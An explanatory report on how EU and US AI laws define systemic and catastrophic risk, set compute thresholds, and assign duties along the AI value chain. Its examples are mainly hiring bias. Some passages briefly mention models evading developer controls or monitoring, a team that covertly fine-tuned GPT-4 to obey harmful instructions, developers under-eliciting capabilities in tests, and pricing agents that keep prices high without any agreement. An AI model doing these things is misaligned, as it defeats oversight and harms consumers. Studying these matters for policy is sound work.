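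They suggest reading the phrase broadly. The EU market has always operated within a legal framework that includes fundamental rights, so a serious violation of those rights could itself be an effect on the market. They accept that the text doesn't settle this, because it appears to require a market effect in addition to the harm to rights. In the longer term, they propose deleting the phrase.

The condition is less of a problem for hiring than for most social harms, because hiring takes place in a market. Biased screening can put the wrong people in jobs and leave employers with worse staff. But if, as Peng and Garg object, sharing a model changes who gets jobs and not how many people have one, a developer can argue that the market as a whole has barely changed. The investigator would then need evidence of actual hires to show that people are poorly matched to jobs or that some groups are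 left out.

### Where the harm comes from

Hacker and colleagues also propose a broader scheme of their own, with four levels at which systemic risk can arise:

- **Single model:** many organisations depend on one model, so its failures appear everywhere.
- **Several models:** different models fail together, perhaps because their developers trained them on similar data.
- **Model and platform:** a large online service spreads or amplifies what a model produces. The authors' example is Grok, whose sexual images of people who had not consented spread on X.
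- **Model and institution:** a public authority or financial firm builds a model into important decisions, as when a police force uses software trained on past arrests to decide where to patrol.

The scheme helps find the weak point in a legal argument. Article 3(65) best fits the single-model level, because it describes a risk spreading from a model to the products built on it. It fits poorly when the employers use models from different companies. Each developer can say that its own model spreads nothing unusual, and the harm comes from the similarity between the models, which no developer passed down a value chain. According to the paper, the Act differs here from financial regulation, which covers how banks and markets interact as well as the properties of each bank.

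### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) is the most detailed guide to what providers should assess. Providers that choose to sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Every signatory must consider four specified systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. None of these covers applicants who can't get an interview. Harmful manipulation might cover an assistant that steadily turns its users against other people, but probably only if the effect is strong enough.

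Measure 2.1 could still cover the harm, because it requires providers to look for other systemic risks as well. As Hacker and colleagues explain, the provider must consider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then compares each candidate risk with the elements of the legal definition. The Code also describes characteristics that tend to make a risk systemic, including dependence on reach, compounding effects and difficulty of reversal. All three could apply to the harm done to applicants who are rejected everywhere. The Code also lists discrimination among the matters to consider.

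So a provider that never considers hiring would not be following the Code properly. But it may consider hiring, decide that the risk is no worse for its model than for older ones, and stop there. Hacker and colleagues doubt whether providers and the AI Office will give these risks much attention in practice, because the four specified risks dominate the Code. The provider also has to assess its own model, which is unlikely to reveal an overlap with its competitors' models.

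### The best case for coverage

The EU text offers much stronger support for covering these harms than the American laws do. Article 3(65) treats reach as a possible source of significant impact in its own right. Recital 110 connects systemic risk to a model's reach as well as its capabilities, and mentions harmful bias and chain reactions that could affect a whole community. A recital cannot override the articles, but courts use recitals to interpret them. The emphasis on reach and spread suggests that the definition covers more than the behaviour of one model in a laboratory.

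Annex XIII supports this argument. Two of its criteria for designating a model as posing systemic risk concern users. One is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the internal market, which is presumed if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The other is the number of registered end-users. Under Article 51, the Commission may designate a model that has capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models, so it could in principle designate a popular model of only moderate ability.

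Designation brings a model under the heavier duties, but those duties still concern systemic risks as Article 3(65) defines them. Hacker and colleagues argue that Annex XIII itself remains tied to the idea of the most advanced models. They want the Act to define systemic risk broadly first, and then state separately which developers must deal with it. A legislature might reasonably exempt small companies from the work, but it should not do so by defining their models as incapable of causing the harm.

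A model must also be general-purpose before any of this applies. Qureshi and colleagues examined ESM3, a model for designing proteins that might help someone develop a biological weapon. They conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3, even though Annex XIII mentions biological sequences and Recital 110 mentions weapons development, because the Commission's guidelines expect a general-purpose model to generate language and ESM3 generates proteins. A claim about pymetrics, the screening company, would fail for the same reason, because models that judge how applicants play a set of games are not general-purpose.

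Applied to the aggregate harms described so far, and assuming the risk-level reading of the AI Act, the definitions give roughly these results:

| Harm | SB 53 and RAISE Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Employers sharing one advanced model reject the same suitable people | Not covered | Arguable, and stronger if a protected group suffers most |
| Employers using different models reject the same suitable people | Not covered | Weak, because the error does not spread from one model |
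| Pricing agents keep petrol expensive without any agreement | Not covered, because price-fixing is not listed conduct | Arguable if more capable agents do this more readily |
| Trading agents set off a stock-market crash | Not covered without listed conduct, and share losses never count | Arguable, with an obvious effect on the market |
| Assistants gradually isolate many users | Not covered | Weak unless the effect amounts to manipulation |

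### Proposals before Congress

The main federal bill would not change the American column. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan are among the sponsors of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which has been with House committees since 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its definition of catastrophic risk keeps the 50 people, the $1 billion, the single incident and the exclusion of share losses. It adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons, and covers any help that is not publicly available, instead of only expert-level help. (It also has the missing comma, so the single-incident condition more clearly applies to deaths.)

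The definition matters more in this bill than in the state laws because the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A strict definition is easier to defend for that power, since few people would want an official to be able to suspend a widely used model over a disputed statistic about job interviews. But the same definition also governs the developer's assessments and independent reviews, where a broader one would do less damage. Officials could raise the bill's size thresholds by regulation but could not widen its list of risks.

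The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, independent auditing and incident reporting, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). States could still regulate the organisations that deploy and use AI, including employers. It is less clear whether a state could require a developer to report aggregate harms. Supporters of such a rule would say that aggregate harms are not catastrophic risks as the bill defines them, while the developer would probably call it an incident-reporting rule and ask a court to strike it down.

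A draft bill from Anthropic, which Politico published in October 2026, has a similar focus. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Anthropic's earlier policy framework, which Quartz (2026) described in June, also covered the use of AI to speed up AI development, but that danger too comes from advanced capabilities rather than widespread use.

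Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for what counts as a safe model. Since the draft would also override many state laws on frontier AI, Congress would have to act again to add a new kind of risk. Anthropic has promised to revise the wording on state laws. Its head of federal affairs said the draft leaves out some of what the company eventually wants, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

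Some of those further ideas come from an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on pacing the development of frontier AI. According to the same statement, the company was still working out in October 2026 whether and how to write them into law. Slower development of new models would not by itself deal with harms from the wide use of existing ones.

Senators were also preparing a bill in September but had not published its text. Semafor reported that Ted Cruz, one of the senators working on it, described its subject as "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". That description probably excludes harms involving hiring, prices or gradual social effects.

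### How readers get the definitions wrong

"Systemic" is the most confusing word in the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. The definition starts from the capabilities of the most advanced models. In finance, the word usually describes a failure that spreads through a whole system, such as one bank's collapse bringing down others, so a reader used to that meaning might assume that the Act covers any failure shared by many AI products. But an old model built into every hospital could be systemically important in the ordinary sense without posing a systemic risk under the Act.

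Under Measure 2.1, risks beyond the four specified in the Code can also count. It is just as easy to be too pessimistic by overlooking this. A provider that considered only the four would be ignoring the measure, and an investigator who did so would give up the best available argument that the law covers the harm.

Summaries can also mislead. The California committee's own synopsis describes catastrophic risks as those that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Someone who read only the synopsis could add up losses from thousands of separate decisions and think the total met the threshold. The full definition, a few pages later, excludes those losses because it requires a single incident involving listed types of conduct.

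A law can cover a model without covering every harm the model causes. Under the EU AI Act, providers of models classified as having systemic risk must assess systemic risks, but not every fault in such a model is a systemic risk. To rely on the Act, the investigator has to show separately that the model falls under these heavier duties and that the harm meets the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65).

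## Checking whether the models involved are large enough to be covered

Most of the heavier duties depend on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer used to train the model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single calculation such as a multiplication. Lawmakers write the totals as powers of ten, so 10²⁵ is a one followed by 25 zeros, and 10²⁶ is ten times as much.

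### What each threshold triggers

| Threshold | Where | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10²³ FLOP, and the model generates language, or makes images or video from text | EU | The Commission normally treats the model as general-purpose, so the basic duties on documentation, copyright and training data apply |
| More than 10²⁵ FLOP | EU | The Act presumes systemic risk, so the provider must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure |
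| More than 10²⁶ operations | California, New York | The model is a frontier model, so its developer must publish a report on it and tell the state about critical safety incidents |
| More than 10²⁶ operations, and annual revenue above $500 million | California, New York | The developer must also publish and follow a safety plan and send the state risk summaries; New York adds a disclosure statement every two years and a fee |

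Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the lowest threshold is only a guide. A model above it is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and a smaller model can be general-purpose if it turns out to be versatile.

The 10²⁵ threshold is in the AI Act itself, but a provider can challenge the presumption it creates. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, which can be before training begins. It may argue at the same time that its model is not among the most advanced. It has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Citing safeguards doesn't help its case, because the Commission considers that the provider must still manage the underlying risk.

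California and New York define a frontier model partly by a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, so a developer cannot exempt a model above it by arguing that the model is harmless. The revenue test uses the previous calendar year and includes affiliates, so a small lab inside a large group can still meet it. New York exempts universities doing academic research and California does not, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law.

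### Estimating a model's compute

A rule of thumb gives a good estimate for many language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. (Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for those the total number of parameters would give too high a figure.)

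Suppose a company trains a model with 32 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.15 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is more than eleven times the lowest threshold, but only about 12% of 10²⁵ and about an eighty-seventh of 10²⁶.

The Commission's guidelines apply the same formula to several real models without naming them. One has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Another has 3.8 billion parameters, more than twice as many, but was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens. Its total is 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, below even the lowest threshold, so the number of parameters alone can mislead.

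The provider of the 1.7-billion-parameter model has the basic EU duties, although a qualifying open-source licence would exempt it from documenting the model. It would have to look for systemic risks and report serious incidents only if it had used about 27 times as much compute or if the Commission designated the model. California and New York would require nothing for this model.

When a developer publishes its chip use instead of its token count, an investigator can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed used. One model in the guidelines took 370,000 hours of chip time on chips with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At 50% utilisation, that gives about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure.

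These methods work best for open-weight models, whose developers often publish the numbers. For closed models, outsiders have to guess, often wrongly. According to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, public estimates of the compute behind the company's Claude models have typically been too high (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026).

### Most new Claude models are below the American threshold

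Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The legal effect depends on whether that figure covers only pretraining, the stage that produces a base model, or post-training as well. Much post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training process rewards good results. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. New York's law also counts later modifications.

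A figure for pretraining alone would therefore not have settled whether the models are covered. But Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has since clarified that Kaplan's figure includes the later training, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026). If Anthropic counted operations as the statute does, most of its 2026 models are not frontier models under California or New York law.

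Anthropic can still be a frontier developer, because a company becomes one by training, or starting to train, a single model above the line, according to the National Law Review. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the LessWrong post, guesses that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models are above it. But the important duties concern frontier models. Anthropic doesn't have to publish SB 53's report for a smaller Claude model, even if most recruitment software uses it, and a harm involving only that model cannot be a catastrophic risk under the Act.

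The EU could treat the same model differently, since a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is at half the American threshold but five times the European one. Kaplan's figure is only an upper limit, so it does not show how many Claude models fall between the two thresholds.

California's threshold was probably meant to cover more models than it does. In early 2025, Anthropic said in a statement posted by Willison (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger. By the end of 2026, most new Claude models were far more capable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet but still below the threshold.

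### Why compute is a poor guide to capability

Better training methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations. Kaplan writes that such progress has contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities. Nesov guesses that new methods in 2026 made training about three times as efficient. If so, a model that would have needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations could be trained with 10²⁶, and a fixed threshold would miss models as capable as some it used to cover.

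The loss is probably uneven. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. A company with little computing power may therefore gain less from a new method than a leading laboratory, and compute is still some indication of who can build the best models.

Distillation, which means training a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher", weakens the measure further. The Commission counts the operations used to generate private training data with the teacher, but not those used to train the teacher. Suppose a teacher with 500 billion parameters generates 100 billion tokens for the 32-billion-parameter model in the example. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 10²³ FLOP and brings the student's total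 to about 1.25 × 10²⁴. The total is the same whether the teacher took 10²⁴ or 10²⁷ operations to train. SB 53's definition does not mention distillation.

The count excludes extra computation done when people use the model. Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer. One that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before a 200-token answer uses roughly a hundred times as much computation as one that answers immediately. A product can also run a model several times and choose the best result. Both methods can improve performance without further training.

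### The case for a cheap first filter

The Commission acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy but considers it the most suitable one for now. Compute combines model size and the amount of data in a single number, which a developer can estimate fairly easily. Because companies reserve computing power in advance, they can also know before training whether they will cross a threshold. A hospital's software supplier can quickly see that a rule with a 10²⁶ threshold doesn't apply to it, without paying for specialist tests.

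Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires California's Department of Technology to consider similar advantages when it recommends new definitions, including whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify coverage. Compute does well on the first two but less well on the third, given how far outsiders had overestimated the compute used to train Claude.

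A rough filter is much easier to defend if someone can correct its mistakes. In the EU, providers can challenge the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. The Commission can also change the threshold or add benchmarks through secondary legislation. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the state's department to send its first report by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can act on it. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Lawmakers removed that power to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly (2025).

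Lowering the American threshold would cover more models. Anthropic's draft federal bill uses 10²⁵ FLOPs. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that leading models use roughly 10²⁷, about 100 times as much, and that the lower threshold could burden smaller developers to the advantage of rich laboratories. Kaplan's figures, published four days later, don't fit that comparison, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models are less than ten times above 10²⁵ and may not exceed it.

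Sacks makes a better point when he predicts, in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), that the bill will eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Cheaper computing does bring more companies over a fixed threshold, but better methods also let more capable models stay under it. Moving the threshold to fix one of these problems makes the other worse.

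### What could replace compute

The most direct alternative is to test what a model can do, but tests go out of date. Understanding AI, a newsletter, traces scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had scored 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. The practical maximum is about 93%, because some questions contain errors, and companies have stopped reporting their scores. A legal threshold of 85% set in 2023 would have identified the best models of the time, but by 2025 that score no longer marked the frontier.

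The AI Act compares models with the most advanced ones of the day instead of using a fixed score, but this means someone must keep measuring the most advanced models. A developer also can't know its model's score before training, and if a high score brings new duties, the developer has a reason not to draw out the model's full abilities in the test. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, has warned that capability evaluations are not on track to play the role people expect of them.

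OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, prefers a measure taken from pretraining. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes comparing developers by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For each token in a sample, one takes the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = average of −ln(p), and perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives the right token a 50% chance every time, its perplexity is 2, and a lower perplexity means better prediction. Pachocki suggests common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. This is a voluntary scheme for slowing development, but a legislature could use the same measure to decide which models a law covers.

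Unlike compute, perplexity takes better training methods into account. For that reason, a METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks perplexity is a much better measure than compute alone, though perhaps not exactly the right one.

One objection to using perplexity is that developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a certain word a 25% chance. If the first treats the word as one token, its perplexity on that word is 4. If the second splits it into two tokens and gives each a 50% chance, its perplexity is 2, although both predict the word equally well. According to Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Measuring perplexity per character of the same text would solve this problem.

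It would not solve the larger problem, which is that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives figures from Kaplan's article. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. The tests did not all use the same settings, so small differences may mean little. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which carries its own safety risks. Anthropic would rather combine tests of finished models with checks on whether they can evade monitoring and how much they contribute to building their successors. That would be more informative, but outside evaluators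 would need access to the laboratories, so it would not be an easy way to screen models.

Company size is simpler to check. A Michigan bill ignores compute and covers any organisation that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. Spending and revenue show who can afford to comply, but they are weak evidence of what a model can do or how many people depend on it. A small company can give away an open-weight model that thousands of firms adopt, and earn almost nothing from it. SB 53's sponsors had originally set the revenue threshold at $100 million, and raising it to $500 million exempted more companies from the heavier duties without making their models any safer. (Some proposals would regulate a developer's whole business instead of individual models.)

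The remaining option is designation by the Commission, which can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The duties start when the Commission informs the provider, who can ask for a reassessment after six months. Designation is the most flexible of these options, but it depends on officials noticing the problem and dealing with models one at a time. It is also hard for providers to predict, while predictability is the main advantage of a numerical threshold.

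### Weak models with many users

Compute thresholds can miss a highly capable model built with little compute, or a model of modest ability that does harm because many firms use it. Better capability measures would help catch the first kind of model but not the second, which would still score modestly.

The largest model that Bone and colleagues tested in their hiring experiments had 35 billion parameters. Even if its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the most in any of the Commission's examples, its training compute would be about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It would need about 48 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and about 480 trillion to reach 10²⁶. So the models that tended to reject the same applicants were probably all below the thresholds for the heavier duties. The laws also apply these thresholds to each model separately, without adding up the compute of models whose shared mistakes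 keep someone out of work.

The EU's rebuttal procedure could widen this gap over time. The Commission says that the threshold for "high-impact capabilities" will rise as the best models improve. A newly notified model just over 10²⁵ FLOP may therefore have a stronger case for exemption each year, no matter how many employers rely on it. The Commission could still designate it because of its reach, and a duty based on the number of users would avoid the problem. A weak model may do more of this kind of harm than a strong one, because more firms can afford to run it.

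## Tracing who is responsible after a model is modified or built into a product

When recruitment software rejects someone, several firms may have worked on the model inside it, and the version in use may differ from the one the developer tested. The EU's AI Act gives duties to the developer of a general-purpose model, the firm that sells a finished system for a sensitive purpose, and the organisation that uses the system. It also moves some of those duties when a firm further down the chain changes the system or its purpose. The frontier laws in California and New York have no such rules.

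### The new dates

Older guides to the Act give the wrong dates, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it in July 2026. (Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the additions in green and the deletions in red.)

Article 53, on the developer's duties, has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Omnibus did not move that date. Articles 25, 26 and 27 concern "high-risk" AI systems, and for recruitment software the Act originally set a date of 2 August 2026. The European Union's official text now gives two later dates:

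- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

The regulation's preamble explains the delay by late technical standards and by slow progress in setting up national authorities. (The Omnibus also added some rules, including a ban on "nudifier" apps.)

Some firms will have no high-risk duties even after December 2027. A system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the preamble says that selling a single unit exempts the whole type. A company that sells its first recruitment package in November 2027 could keep selling the same version to hundreds of employers, and those employers would have no deployer's duties either. Replacing the underlying model would probably end the exemption, which gives the company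 a reason to keep the old one. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### What the developer must tell firms that build on its model

Article 53 requires a developer to give documentation to any firm that wants to build the model into its own system. The documentation must explain the model's abilities and limits well enough for that firm to meet its legal duties. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, the number of parameters, the licence, and the type and origin of the training data.

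Training compute is not on that list, though the developer must record it for regulators. The developer also doesn't have to say who else uses the model, so an integrator cannot tell from the documents how many competing products are likely to make the same mistakes.

Firms that use open-weight models may get less documentation. A developer that releases a model under a qualifying open-source licence doesn't have to supply this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk, so the firm building on it has to rely on whatever the developer chose to publish.

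An integrator can become responsible for a model that it hasn't changed. Some developers release a model outside the EU and clearly forbid its use within the EU. If a software company builds that model into a product and sells the product in the EU anyway, the European Commission treats the company as the model's provider, so the company would owe the Commission documentation for the model.

### When a customer becomes the provider

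The company that sells a recruitment package is the provider of a high-risk system and has most of the duties, including risk management, testing and technical documentation. Under Article 25, a distributor, an employer or anyone else can take over that role in three ways:

- by putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- by substantially modifying a high-risk system, meaning a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or purpose;
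- by turning a system that was not high-risk to a high-risk use.

The last of these can happen by accident. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg give the example of a human-resources department that uses ChatGPT for a first screening of a few candidates. In their view, the company immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if someone checks every result by hand.

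When the role moves, the original provider is no longer the provider of that system. The Omnibus specifies that it must still give the new provider enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and allow access for testing. A breach can now bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But these duties don't apply if the original provider clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The human-resources department might then have to document and test a system whose workings it can't see, with no right to the supplier's help under this rule.

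Article 25(4) offers another route to the information. The provider of a high-risk system and any firm that supplies a model or component for it must agree in writing on what information, access and help the supplier will give. This requirement covers both the start-up that fine-tuned the model for the recruitment package and the developer of a general-purpose model, even if that model is open-source. However, it is hard to see how a software company would get a signature from a developer whose model it downloaded.

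These rules make sense for a single altered product, but they split responsibility for a widely used one among many providers. If 50 employers each substantially modify the same package, each becomes the provider responsible for its own version, and the company that designed the package is not the provider of any of those versions.

### What the employer must do

An employer that uses the package as sold is a deployer. Article 26 requires it to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers and applicants about its use. The employer must also watch how the system performs and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. A breach of discrimination law can count as a serious incident. A pattern of rejections that appears only across several employers would not trigger the duty to report.

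Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong. It must then send the results to the national authority.

The duty to carry out an assessment covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A city council that uses AI to screen job applicants would need an assessment, but a private company hiring for itself, such as a supermarket chain, would not.

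Even where the duty applies, each deployer assesses only its own use. A bank has to consider the borrowers it might wrongly refuse, but not whether every other bank would refuse them too. Deployers may also rely on assessments that others have already made in similar cases, so 20 banks could all overlook the same problem. The Omnibus lets deployers refer to their data-protection assessments instead of repeating them, and requires the AI Office to produce a standard questionnaire. Article 27 doesn't require the questionnaire to include a question about which base model the system uses, but including one would let authorities count how many deployers depend on the same model.

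For a recruitment package, the duties fall roughly as follows:

| Party | Role under the Act | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose model | Give documentation to regulators and to firms that build on the model | 2 August 2025 |
| Start-up that fine-tunes the model | Supplier, and rarely a model provider | Agree in writing what help it will give the software company | 2 December 2027 |
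| Software company | Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, test the system and document it | 2 December 2027 |
| Employer using the package as sold | Deployer | Follow instructions, oversee, monitor and report incidents | 2 December 2027 |
| Employer using an ordinary chatbot to screen applicants | Provider and deployer | The software company's duties as well as its own | 2 December 2027 |

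Most of the information moves down the chain, from the developer towards the employer. The employer reports problems to the software company, but no general rule requires the software company or the start-up to pass them on to the developer. A modifier also doesn't have to tell the developer what it changed or who its customers are, unless their contract requires it. The developer could be the only firm able to correct a fault in all the products, and might never hear about it.

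### When a modifier becomes a model provider

Article 25 covers finished systems, and the Act has no rule for when a firm that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version. Under the Commission's guidelines, the firm becomes the provider if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification that uses more than one third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

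The 32-billion-parameter model described earlier took about 1.15 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 6 trillion tokens. Suppose the start-up fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens, which would be 100,000 job applications of 1,000 tokens each:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

One third of the original compute is about 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP, or 20,000 times what the start-up used. Because the number of parameters is the same in both calculations, the test depends only on the amount of text. The start-up would need more than 2 trillion tokens, or 2 billion job applications, to reach the threshold.

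If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute went into the original model, it compares the compute it used for the modification with a fixed figure, which is one third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and one third of 10²³ FLOP if it doesn't. Even the lower figure would be about 1,700 times the start-up's compute.

A modifier that crosses the threshold usually has duties only for what it changed: it must document the modification and summarise the data it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the safety duties. The Commission says that few modifications may currently meet the threshold and that the test is mainly meant for the future. It also leaves some doubt about who counts as the modifier when a customer fine-tunes a model through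 the developer's service, because the developer may still control the parameters.

If twenty thousand start-ups each did the same fine-tuning, their combined compute would reach the threshold, but no rule counts it together. That number is plausible, given how many organisations were already using Microsoft's service for OpenAI models in 2023. According to Hacker and Holweg, an earlier draft of the guidelines would also have made a modifier a provider if its compute and the original developer's together first passed 10²⁵ FLOP. The final guidelines leave this out. Even the draft rule added the developer's compute to that of only one modifier, not to that of all the firms that modified the same model.

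Adding up every firm's compute would not measure aggregate harm well. If 20,000 firms train the same model on very different records, their products may come to make different mistakes, so an applicant rejected by one firm might be accepted by another. If the firms use similar records, their products may all make the same new mistake, even though the total compute is identical. No one has a legal duty to examine the modified versions together.

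### How small changes raise risk

Williams and colleagues describe two ways modifiers can make a model more dangerous. One is by weakening its safeguards, deliberately or not. They cite a team that covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's own service so it would act on harmful instructions.

A modifier can also make the model more capable, for example by connecting it to a search engine, writing a program that lets it act as an agent, or having it produce several answers and choose the best. In research that Williams and colleagues cite, most such techniques improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many improved them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Several involve little or no further training, so the one-third test would not flag them.

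Williams and colleagues nonetheless advise against placing duties on modifiers in general. Modifiers are too numerous and varied, from individuals to multinationals, for one set of rules to suit them all. Compliance costs are hardest on small firms, which might leave the market, or ignore the law if they thought nobody would check. A regulator would have to spread its staff across thousands of firms, and there may not be enough specialists to assess safety properly at all of them. Modifiers may also be unable to find the risks they create, because they know only part of how the original model works. Verified cases of harm from modifications are also, in the paper's words, "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm.

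One proposal would start with voluntary guidance and would require developers to consider likely modifications in their own risk assessments. A developer might limit fine-tuning, check who its customers are, or leave a safety margin for later improvements, though many of these measures are impractical for open-weight models. If harm continued, a regulator could add duties for a small group of modifiers. The duties would apply to those modifying a model that the law already covers who had either knowingly altered its safeguards in a significant way or had other reason to think the risk had become unacceptable. These modifiers would register with the regulator and show that the risk was acceptable or that they had dealt with it.

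This plan is sensible for a firm that strips the safeguards from a powerful model, but it would do much less about aggregate harm. A start-up that fine-tunes a model on ordinary hiring records would be right to think that its own product poses no unacceptable risk. Williams and colleagues also mention the lighter option of requiring modifiers only to register or keep documents, so that regulators learn who they are and what they do. This might be more useful against aggregate harm than a safety assessment from each firm, because a register could show how many products share a base model.

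### Testing the original and the modified model

Hacker and Holweg think the one-third test is too narrow on its own. Even a little fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways, and some changes, such as new standing instructions or a link to a database, use no training compute. They would keep the compute threshold but add "consequence scanning", in which the modifier considers who its change might affect and how. A modifier would become a provider if it crossed the threshold or if the scan revealed a major risk. Fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data would normally pass the scan, but fine-tuning on data with a known bias would fail it, however little compute it took.

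They propose sharing the work through "federated compliance". The developer tests the original model on standard benchmarks and publishes the results. The modifier repeats those tests on its own version and adds others that suit the product's actual use. Any difference between the two sets of results shows what the modification did.

If the original model marks older applicants down by 4 points and a start-up's recruitment version marks them down by 10, the developer is responsible for the first 4 points and the start-up for the other 6. If several firms' versions all show the same 4-point penalty, the developer can correct the fault for everyone. This would improve on the present rules, under which each firm can blame the other.

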